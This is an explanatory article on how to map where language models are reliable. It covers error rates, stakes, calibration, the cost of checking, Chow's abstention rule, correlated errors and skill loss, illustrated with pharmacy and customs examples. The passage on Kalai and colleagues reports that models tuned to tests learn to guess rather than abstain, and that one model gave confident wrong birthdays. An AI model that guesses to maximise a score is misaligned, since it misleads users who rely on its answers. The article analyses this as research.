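# Mapping where language models are reliable: task difficulty, stakes and delegation

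## What a reliability map is, and the terms it needs

A reliability map shows how often one artificial intelligence (AI) model errs on each kind of task its users give it, and therefore which tasks they can hand over. The models covered here are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of text, and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Users need a map because their performance is uneven across tasks. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

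Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives the same model three jobs in one morning: drafting an email to a colleague, summarising a supply contract, and calculating an antibiotic dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The email is easy to delegate. The pharmacist knows what it should say, reads it in twenty seconds and fixes a clumsy phrase, and any mistake that slips through would require only an apology.

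The contract is harder. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) had four models extract clauses from 510 commercial contracts and used another AI model to compare each clause with expert annotations. Between 51% and 57% of the clauses that the models located correctly contained an error. The error rate was 65–74% for amounts and obligations, but 29–35% for dates. The judging model counted even a single dropped exception as an error, so a working lawyer might find the extractions better than these rates suggest. Still, all four models made more errors on obligations than on dates.

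On dosing, *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six assistants on three difficult kidney cases in the summer of 2025. Agreement with the medical literature ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians. When one investigator repeated the same prompt to the same assistant, the recommended daily doses differed by 0 to 1,000%. These figures are a poor guide to routine doses today, because the cases were deliberately hard and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but a dosing error can still injure someone.

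To judge whether the model is good, this pharmacist needs to know both how often it errs on this kind of task and how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it. One can't be inferred from the other. In *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with guidelines on how long patients should stop blood-thinning drugs before regional anaesthesia at nearly the same rate (64% and 62%). ChatGPT's waiting times were too short in 20% of evaluations, which could lead to a needle being inserted before the drug had cleared, and never too long. Gemini's were too short in 12% and erred on the side of caution in 22%. Both measures are still needed for newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 12% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' respiratory questions were not clinically acceptable,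 while 3.3% contained a major safety error.

### How a model produces an answer, right or wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. It normally picks with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same answer.

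In practice, outputs still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token the model chooses. In one test at temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so different outputs are not necessarily errors, but in a dose calculation the outputs may differ in a number. How often outputs vary also depends on the model. In *Quantifying non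 deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small commercial model gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and a small open model did so less than a tenth of the time.

Variation matters more in an agent, because it may have already acted on a mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a database or an email account, which it uses over a series of steps to reach a goal. According to NIST, the US standards institute, agents can now work for hours without supervision, debug code and manage calendars.

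A language model's wrong answers read as well as its right ones because the same process writes both, and fluency is far easier to learn from text than individual facts are. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training might teach the model to abstain, meaning to decline or to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests therefore reward guessing. One model, when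 asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Reading a model's working does not help much either. Hambrick and colleagues describe a case involving a 10-kilogram toddler on dialysis. Claude computed the clearance rate correctly and applied standard equations, but recommended 320–400 milligrams of antibiotic a day when the literature supports 800–1,200.

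### The working terms

Suppose the hospital's purchasing office has a model summarise 200 contracts. The invented figures below all come from that office.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One particular case of a task | One of the 200 contracts |
| Accuracy | The share of instances a model gets right on average | 180 correct summaries out of 200, or 90% |
| Reliability | How consistently and predictably a model succeeds, across repeated runs, changed wording and new instances, and how bounded its failures are | Five runs on one contract give five correct summaries; a less reliable model gives three |
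| Stakes | The loss from an error that nobody catches, including whether anyone can undo it | A missed renewal date costs $40,000; a misspelt name costs nothing |
| Checking | A person's or program's effort to find errors before anyone uses the output | A reviewer finds 16 of the 20 faulty summaries, a detection rate of 80%, and four get through |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate | Of 50 summaries with 80% confidence, 40 are correct |
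| Discrimination | The ability of a confidence score to rank successes above failures | Pair a correct summary with a faulty one, and the correct one has the higher score 90 times in 100 |
| Capability zone | A set of similar tasks on which the user knows one model's error rate well enough, for given stakes, to delegate, delegate and check, or keep the work | The model misreads 3 renewal dates in 1,000, and the office delegates that job with a check on large contracts |

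### Two models with 90% accuracy

The difference between accuracy and reliability is clearest when two models have the same accuracy. For example, an office might give each model 1,000 contracts. One model fails on the 100 contracts with handwritten amendments and succeeds on all the others. The other fails on 100 random contracts, a different set each time the office runs it.

Staff can see handwriting before they run anything, so they can keep those 100 contracts, hand over the other 900, and get no errors. With random failures, no such sorting rule exists. Whichever 100 contracts the office holds back, only about 10 of the failures will be among them, and about 90 will remain in the other 900. Testing a few dozen typed and handwritten contracts is enough to reveal the handwriting problem, whereas more tests of the random model only give a more exact estimate of its 10% failure rate, without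 showing where the errors will fall. The random model can also fail on a contract it handled correctly before. The chance that five runs in a row all succeed is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59% (a later section treats this measure, pass^k).

If random failures are independent and the answers are easy to compare, the office can run each contract three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the expected errors from 100 to 28. This triples the cost, and the remaining 28 errors are still scattered. Repetition would not help with the handwriting problem, or with a model that fails every time on a fixed tenth of contracts that nobody can recognise in advance. That model is perfectly consistent but just as hard to map as the random one, so how easy a map is to draw depends on whether a person can spot the pattern of failures before delegating.

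*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between fixed and shifting failures. It divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. It also argues that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability unless a model always succeeds, which would make it consistent by definition. In its tests of 15 models, two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two in the example. The contract study found a pattern strong enough to use, with dates much safer than obligations, but there were still many errors within each type.

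### Calibration and discrimination

If failures follow no visible pattern, the model's own confidence might still indicate them. Users can ask for a confidence figure with each answer, and this figure can be good or bad in two separate ways.

If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and attaches 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A second model with the same accuracy might attach 95% to each correct answer and 85% to each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because the answers it gives 85% confidence are all wrong, but a user who accepts only answers above 90% gets all 70 correct ones and no errors. The usual measure of discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance,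 and 1 is perfect ranking.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding what to send to a person. Calibration makes the threshold easier to choose, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) explains, but correcting the percentages without reordering the answers does not increase the share of questions a model can answer within a fixed error rate, because the same wrong answers still rank above the same right ones. Calibration matters on its own when someone acts on the confidence number itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a software team that blocks code changes whenever an agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence, then discovers that bugs reported with 90% confidence are real only 55% of the time.

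The record on discrimination is weak. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, twelve models of the GPT-4 generation averaged 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) again found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved markedly in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse. Caveats in words can also fail to discriminate. In the dosing study, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its scored responses, which was candid but gave a pharmacist no way to tell which of the 18 doses to distrust.

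### Zones as cuts in a continuum

Error rates and the harm from errors vary continuously, and people divide them into categories to make decisions. Aviation regulators, for instance, sort failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and set a target probability for each, below one in a billion flight hours for the catastrophic class. The boundaries of capability zones are set in the same way. The pharmacist might delegate emails at an error rate of 9% but refuse to delegate doses at 0.3%. If the hospital adds a second check on doses, the boundary moves even though the model has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about supervision: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

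Zones also make it easier to apply the engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, which demands the system will meet, and under what conditions. Nobody has settled these for a general-purpose agent, which may meet any website or instruction, but an office can settle them in an afternoon for a zone such as "renewal dates in typed supply contracts".

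Two studies explain why users cannot draw the cuts by intuition. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 management consultants, introduced the term *jagged frontier* for the uneven boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary does not follow human ideas of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a *safe operating region*, a range of difficulty in which a model almost never errs or people almost always catch its errors. The models of that time had very little of this region.

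A zone covers only the tasks that were tested, not similar ones. An earlier study reported 100% accuracy for GPT-4o on children's doses, but *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* reported 76.7% for the same model at spotting errors in children's prescriptions. A zone also applies to only one set-up, meaning the prompt, documents and tools around the model. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* tested models on decisions after abnormal cervical screening, using either a plain clinical prompt or a package built on the treatment guideline. With the package, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers free of unsafe major errors rose from 80% to 98.9%. GPT-5.3's share rose from 95.6% to 100%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of that size.

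A zone also applies to only one model version at one date. Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the product name, and an update may alter both the quality of the answers and their calibration. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives this as a limit on its own results. The purchasing office should therefore record the model version, prompt and test date beside its figure of 3 errors in 1,000, and test again when the version or prompt changes.

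## When delegation pays: success rate, stakes and the cost of checking

A person who has a task and a model can do the work by hand, delegate it and use the result without checking, or delegate it and check the result before using it. The best choice depends on the stakes, how often the model and the person make errors, how much time, effort and money each option takes, and how many of the errors checking catches.

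An invented freight company files customs declarations. A clerk's time costs $60 per declaration, and the clerk gets 97% of them right. A model costs $1 per declaration and gets 92% right. A reviewer can check each of the model's drafts for $10 and catches half of the faulty ones. The clerk then redoes those by hand for another $60 each, again with 97% success. L is the loss in dollars when a faulty declaration reaches customs.

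### The expected cost of each option

The expected cost of an option is its average cost per declaration. For manual work, this is 60 + 0.03L, the clerk's time plus a 3% chance of the loss L. For delegating without checking, it is 1 + 0.08L.

With checking, the model and the reviewer together cost $11 per declaration. The model errs on 8% of declarations and the reviewer catches half of those errors, so the clerk redoes 4% of all declarations, which adds an average of $2.40. The reviewer misses the other half, leaving errors in 4% of declarations, and the clerk gets 3% of the redone ones wrong, which adds another 0.12%. The total per declaration is therefore 13.40 + 0.0412L.

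Delegating without checking is cheapest until L reaches about $320 (12.40 divided by 0.0388), where checking costs the same. Checking is then cheapest until L reaches about $4,160 (46.60 divided by 0.0112), where manual work costs the same. Above $4,160, it is cheapest for the clerk to do the work.

| Loss from an uncaught error | By hand | Delegate unchecked | Delegate and check, 50% of errors found | Delegate and check, 80% of errors found |
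|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (a late fee) | $63 | $9 | $18 | $17 |
| $2,000 (a fine) | $120 | $161 | $96 | $51 |
| $20,000 (a spoiled shipment) | $660 | $1,601 | $837 | $373 |

The model makes nearly three times as many errors as the clerk but is still the better choice when stakes are low. Over 100 declarations, it saves $5,900 and makes five more errors, so even without a reviewer it would be cheaper overall than the clerk as long as each error cost less than $1,180.

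### Why the boundary depends on the checker

If the reviewer finds 80% of the errors, the clerk redoes 6.4% of declarations and the fixed part of the cost rises to $14.84. Now 1.8% of declarations reach customs with an error, compared with 3% when the clerk does the work. Because checked delegation has a lower fixed cost and a lower error rate than manual work, it is cheaper than manual work however large L is, and the $20,000 shipment now goes to the model instead of the clerk.

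Manual work is no longer cheapest at any stakes once the reviewer finds more than about 64% of errors. The upper boundary rises quickly as the detection rate approaches that level, from about $2,500 at 40% to $4,160 at 50% and $13,400 at 60%. A better model has the same effect. With a reviewer who finds half of the errors, manual work stops being cheapest at any stakes once the model succeeds on more than about 94.2% of declarations. A capability zone therefore depends on both the model and the reviewer, and a company that replaces an experienced reviewer with a novice has to redraw it. People often check badly, as later sections show, so nobody should assume a detection rate of 80% without measuring it.

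The result is also partly due to an uneven comparison, because the reviewer checks the model's work but not the clerk's. If the same reviewer checked the clerk's work for $10 and found 80% of the errors, 0.7% of manual declarations would go out wrong. Manual work with a check would then be cheapest above about $5,050.

If the reviewer who finds half of the errors also sends back 10% of the correct drafts, the clerk redoes many more declarations, and checking is cheapest only between about $500 and $2,940.

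The cost of a check depends on the task. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, argues that delegation pays when checking is much cheaper than producing. Someone who delegates the comparison of a supplier's price list with a contract can quickly check row counts, totals and clause numbers. To check a summary of customer feedback, the same person has to read the feedback, which is the work they meant to delegate. The customs figures support Bradshaw's rule when checking is weak, because at a detection rate of 50%, a check that costs more than about $43 is never worth buying. At high stakes the rule is too strict. With a detection rate of 80%, even a $60 check makes delegation the cheapest of the three options once the stakes exceed about $1,030, because the company is then paying for accuracy rather than saved time.

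### Chow's rule for declining to answer

So far we have assumed that every declaration has the same 92% chance of being right. If the model gives a usable confidence figure with each answer, the company can decide case by case. The standard method is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and comes from research on pattern recognition.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, declining to answer costs D and an error costs E. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Answering has a lower expected cost than declining when (1 − p)E is below D, so a user should accept an answer only if p exceeds 1 − D/E. For example, *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assumes that having a human sort a support ticket costs 1 unit and sending it to the wrong team costs 5, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Above the threshold,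 a more precise estimate of p does not change the decision. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a user with this threshold would treat 88% and 96% alike.

A test can use the same rule for scoring. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. If t is 80%, an error loses 4 points, whereas the usual tests deduct nothing.

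When the customs office declines to use the model's draft, someone else must do the work. If the clerk does it, the cost in dollars is 60 + 0.03L, where L is the cost of an error, so declining costs $120 when an error costs $2,000. Under Chow's rule, the office should then use the draft only when confidence is above 1 − 120/2,000, or 94%. When a reviewer is also available, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. If the reviewer finds half of the errors at every level of confidence, it is cheapest to use a draft unchecked above about 98.9%, to check it between 89.6% and 98.9%, and to give the job to the clerk below 89.6%. The model's average of 92% falls in the middle band, which is why checking was the cheapest option for the $2,000 fine in the table. Comparing the three options therefore applies Chow's rule to a whole set of tasks, using the average success rate instead of a confidence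 figure for each task.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calibrates an agent's confidence before applying the rule. In Gupta's results on a public set of 47,837 tickets, a simple statistical classifier did best with a threshold of 60% on its raw scores, not the theoretical 80%, which suggests that the scores understated its accuracy. With that threshold, the share of tickets sent to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the cost per ticket fell by 38% compared with routing everything automatically.

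The language models in that study did much worse. After seeing some examples, GPT-4o mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%. Recalibration changed every confidence score to 48%, which was close to the model's actual accuracy but gave no way to tell which tickets to trust. At the 80% threshold, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a human. These were small models that weren't given definitions of the categories, so stronger models with better prompts would probably sort more tickets.

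If a user lets the model decide when to abstain, its threshold may not match the user's stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By Chow's rule, that threshold suits a user for whom an error is only 1.6 times as bad as an abstention.

Stating the threshold in the prompt may not help either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording rather than the number. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain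 more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstained. A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead, but it needs calibration data from the same kind of task. When Moon calibrated such a program on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse at 75% than the abstention line.

### When a worker's best choice harms the employer

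The customs example treats the company as a single decision-maker. In many offices the clerk decides how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and the clerk does not pay the fine. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this situation. A worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort put into checking, both between 0 and 1. Let h and m be the success rates of the human and the model, and f(s) the detection rate that effort s achieves. Then:

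success = (1 − d)h + dm + d(1 − m)f(s)h

The terms are the tasks that the worker does correctly by hand, those that the model gets right, and the model's errors that the worker finds and corrects. With the customs figures, full delegation and a detection rate of 50%, the formula gives 95.88%, which matches the 4.12% error rate above. The cost follows the same logic, with H and M for the cost of doing the task by hand and with the model, and V(s) for the cost of checking:

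cost = (1 − d)H + d[M + V(s) + (1 − m)f(s)H]

More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns. By default, the model succeeds on 65% of tasks at no cost, and the worker succeeds on 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the full cost of effort. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and counts only 30% of that cost.

If a worker who is poor at checking delegates everything, the success rate falls by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker, so the expected loss is 1.4 units, and delegating is worthwhile whenever it saves more effort than that. (The paper states this as a threshold of 0.72 on its scale of worker efficiency.) For the employer the difference is 26 units, so the expected loss is 2.6, against a saving of only 30% of the effort. The employer would gain only if the task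 took more than 8.7 units of effort by hand, and in this setting it never takes more than 5. If the task takes 1.5 units, delegating raises the worker's payoff from 3.0 to 3.1 and cuts the employer's from 7.05 to 4.9. The worker delegates because they have less to lose from a failure, not because they are lazy or mistaken about the model.

The switches between regimes are abrupt because the worker's payoff is linear in d, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating a tenth of the tasks raises the payoff, delegating all of them raises it ten times as much, so the best d is either 0 or 1. A worker who needs 1.3 units of effort per task does everything by hand, while one who needs 1.5 delegates everything. In a third regime, workers who are good enough at checking delegate everything and check the results.

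Improvements can therefore make results worse. Take a worker who needs 1 unit of effort per task and works by hand. As this worker gets better at checking, delegating with checks eventually becomes slightly more attractive than working by hand. The worker switches when they can find only about 35% of the model's errors, and success falls from 75% to 74.1%. The employer is slightly worse off until the worker's checking improves further.

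A better model can lead to worse results. If the model's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with the same 1 unit of effort and no skill at checking switches to unchecked delegation. Success on the task then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. A worker who wrongly believes that the model has improved makes the same switch, with an even worse result.

Huang and colleagues test these results by varying their assumptions. The boundaries become smoother when tasks are of mixed difficulty or when heavy reliance on the model carries an extra penalty, but the conflict between worker and employer remains. Paying workers for checking reduces this conflict, provided the employer can observe the checking. A larger reward for success helps with some workers and hurts with others.

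These results are theoretical, and the paper chose its numbers to make the effects visible. It also fits the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings, as an illustration rather than a test. Working alone, the clinician labelled all 14 possible findings correctly in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, taking about a third less time. The formula then implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. These results differ by only one to three cases, far too few for a conclusion about AI in radiology. But an employer who records the same four things (the worker's success alone, the AI's success alone, their success together, and the time taken) can estimate a detection rate without watching anyone check.

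### Reliability ceilings from missing context

Some errors would remain even with a perfect model, because the input does not determine the right output. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this limit in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The reliability ceiling of a task is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes:

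R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the input, Y is the right output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose a garment could fall under eight equally likely tariff codes, which is three bits of uncertainty. The invoice rules out all but two, one for cotton and one for polyester. This removes two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. No model can beat this from the invoice alone, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks. The ceiling measures the share of uncertainty removed, which differs from the success rate: the best possible guess here is right half of the time, because two equally likely codes remain.

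Majumdar divides the gap between the ceiling and 1 into a resolvable part and a subjective part. Uncertainty about the garment's fabric is resolvable because a product sheet states the fabric, and a model given the sheet has a ceiling of 1. The subjective part comes from questions that have no fixed answer because readers differ, such as which of two appeals against a fine is more persuasive. Extra context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by at most the resolvable part.

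Missing context lowers the model's success rate in the cost comparison, and the company can pay to supply it. If attaching the product sheet cost $5 and raised the success rate from 92% to 96%, the cost of delegating and checking would fall from $96 to $58 when a missed error costs $2,000, even with the reviewer who finds only half of the errors. Manual work would never be the cheapest option. Missing context may also explain part of the clerk's advantage, since the clerk can phone the supplier.

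Based on this division, the paper recommends that firms automate arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code directly, because their ceiling is 1. Factual questions, loosely specified code and medical diagnosis can reach 1 in principle, so the paper advises firms to supply the missing documents, tools or clarifications first. For creative writing and open-ended advice, it recommends leaving the subjective part to a person.

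The advice to automate fully specified tasks goes further than the theory supports. A ceiling of 1 means only that perfect work is possible. A given model may fall well short of it, so the firm still needs to know the model's actual success rate and the stakes. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. The evidence for it is indirect: top scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while the maths tests that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. Inconsistent grading of the writing tests could produce the same pattern.

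The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right output. Many different programs pass the same tests, so code has a ceiling of 1 if passing the tests is all that matters. Similarly, a ceiling on creative writing matters little to an office that would accept any competent cover letter.

### Rare and irreversible losses

The cost comparison uses a single average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 99 in 100 faulty declarations cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million because it lets dangerous cargo through. The true average is about $10,100, at which manual work is the better choice if the reviewer finds half of the errors. A company that looks back at 50 past errors has a 60% chance of finding only $100 errors. It would then set L at $100 and delegate without checking.

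Even a correct expected cost may be the wrong guide to whether to delegate, because it counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A large insurer can reason that way, but a firm that $1 million would bankrupt cannot. Expected cost is also a poor guide when an error could kill someone, because money cannot reverse a death.

The alternative is a minimum standard, such as a rule that no declaration for hazardous goods leaves without a human check. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain that minimising expected loss gives less weight to less likely events, whereas a standard applies in full whenever the event occurs. With a standard, the organisation also doesn't need to estimate the probability of rare events, which it can seldom learn from its own history, but it spends somewhat more in ordinary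 times.

Limiting what the model can do also reduces the loss L when it fails. Bradshaw suggests listing in advance everything that an agent can read and change. An agent that writes to a draft sheet can cause an hour of rework, while one that can send payments or delete records can cause a loss far larger than the value of its task.

### Errors that coincide

In the customs formula, the clerk succeeds on 97% of the declarations that the reviewer sends back. But the model got these declarations wrong, so they may be hard for people too. If the clerk succeeded on only 70% of them, manual work would again be cheapest above about $8,700, even with the better reviewer.

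Shared errors are a bigger concern when the checker is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The threefold vote in the previous section cut errors sharply only under the assumption that failures are independent.

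Checking whether models contradict themselves does not catch every error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a checker can see that. But sometimes two models both accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Each was consistent and agreed with the other, so no contradiction revealed the error.

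A single detection rate also may not show that a checker misses some kinds of error entirely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated using AI to flag mistakes in payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate. At 100%, only 21 did, because the AI could not detect some types of error. Adding ordinary human review, which also covered cases without a flag, raised those counts to 25 and 27. Similarly, a company that tests its reviewer only on misread weights may learn nothing about how often the reviewer misses a wrong tariff code.

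### Success rates that nobody knows exactly

The boundaries also depend on the model's success rate being 92%. If the true rate is 88%, the upper boundary with the weaker reviewer falls from $4,160 to about $1,430, and if it is 95%, manual work is never cheapest. The lower boundary moves much less, from about $230 at 88% to $470 at 95%. So a rough estimate is good enough for deciding whether to check at all, but a company needs a precise one before it takes high-stakes work away from people. A later section covers how to get such an estimate from trials.

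This uncertainty does not change the decision for a single declaration, because expected cost rises in a straight line with the error rate and so depends only on the best average estimate of that rate. Over 10,000 declarations the uncertainty matters a great deal, because a mistake in the estimate affects all of them, and a company that starts with a small batch can correct the estimate with little loss.

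Detection rates are harder to learn than success rates, because the company sees every error the reviewer finds but hears of a missed one only if customs complains. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among verified cases. They also suggest counting false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear perfect.

### Skills lost through disuse

The clerk's 97% and the reviewer's detection rate both depend on practice, which delegation takes away. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals. After the hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in effort or patient mix might explain part of the fall.

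Their own simulation shows how an organisation could end up there without being careless. It compares organisations that bear the full cost of errors and use automated checkers of different quality. With the weakest checker, staff and checker together find 86.8% of errors, and staff stay in practice. With the best one, they find 99.3%, but practice is no longer worthwhile, so the organisation drops it. When the checker fails, the practised staff find 75.0% of errors and the unpractised staff 21.5%. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods of the simulation but can't recover the errors missed in the meantime.

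*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one person over time. Skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and the person delegates more whenever the AI performs better. The person ends up with either high skill and little delegation or low skill and full delegation. Both outcomes are stable, and a small difference at the start can decide between them. A better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely and makes delegation look beneficial for longer. This is also a theoretical result.

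The customs comparison would not reveal such a decline. Suppose that after two years of delegating, the clerk's success rate has fallen to 93% and the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 50%. Delegating and checking a declaration with $2,000 at stake now costs $99, up from $51. It still looks like the best choice because manual work has also got worse and now costs $200, up from $120. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate work but no longer judge the result. It proposes giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability so that they keep learning.

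Some industries already require practice. US rules require airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft within the past 90 days before they fly passengers in it, and reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. In Gan and Gan's simulation, keeping enough skill to find at least half of all errors during a breakdown added about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker. It added nothing for organisations with weaker checkers, whose staff were already in practice.

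## Tests that set errors against human ideas of difficulty

People who have no test results for a model usually judge its chances by how hard the task looks. The customs office would expect the model to get a declaration for a box of shirts right more often than one for forty kinds of machine part, and it would give the machine parts to its best reviewer. This makes sense only if the model errs mostly on the instances that people find hard. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2024. Newer models have replaced all the ones they used, but the method works for any model.

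### Putting difficulty on one scale

The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions, often with human feedback on their answers.

The researchers tested each model on five kinds of task. For most kinds, they looked for a feature that anyone can measure before running the model, such as the number of letters in an anagram.

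| Task family | Measure of difficulty | Examples, with the failure rate people expected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe" (18%), "ngiotuq" (50%) |
| Finding the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the named city is | Within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
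| Multiple-choice science questions, basic to graduate level | People's own ratings | What light does in a diamond (37%), the speed of light in moving glass (72%) |
| Reformatting or editing information | Length of the text and amount of editing | Extracting the domain from an email address (39%), shortening the keynotes in an agenda (55%) |

The percentages come from the first of two human studies, an online survey of mostly non-expert participants. The survey put all five families on one scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means that participants expected an average person to fail half the time. The scale measures expected failures rather than actual ones, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

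The researchers gave the models every instance in 15 phrasings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and websites, with the temperature set to zero. A program sorted the resulting answers, about 4.2 million in all, into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers answers that decline, hedge or fail to address the question.

The third category separates models that most tests would score alike. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but the first declines the other 40 while the second answers them all wrongly. Both have 60% accuracy, but the second gives its user 40 false answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported prudence alongside accuracy. Prudence is the share of answers that are either correct or avoidant, and it would be 100% for the first model and 60% for the second.

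### Failures on easy instances

Human expectations of difficulty predicted errors fairly well. As expected difficulty rose, the share of correct answers fell for every model, and the correlation was high except for BLOOM on addition. A user with no other information is therefore right to treat instances that look hard as riskier.

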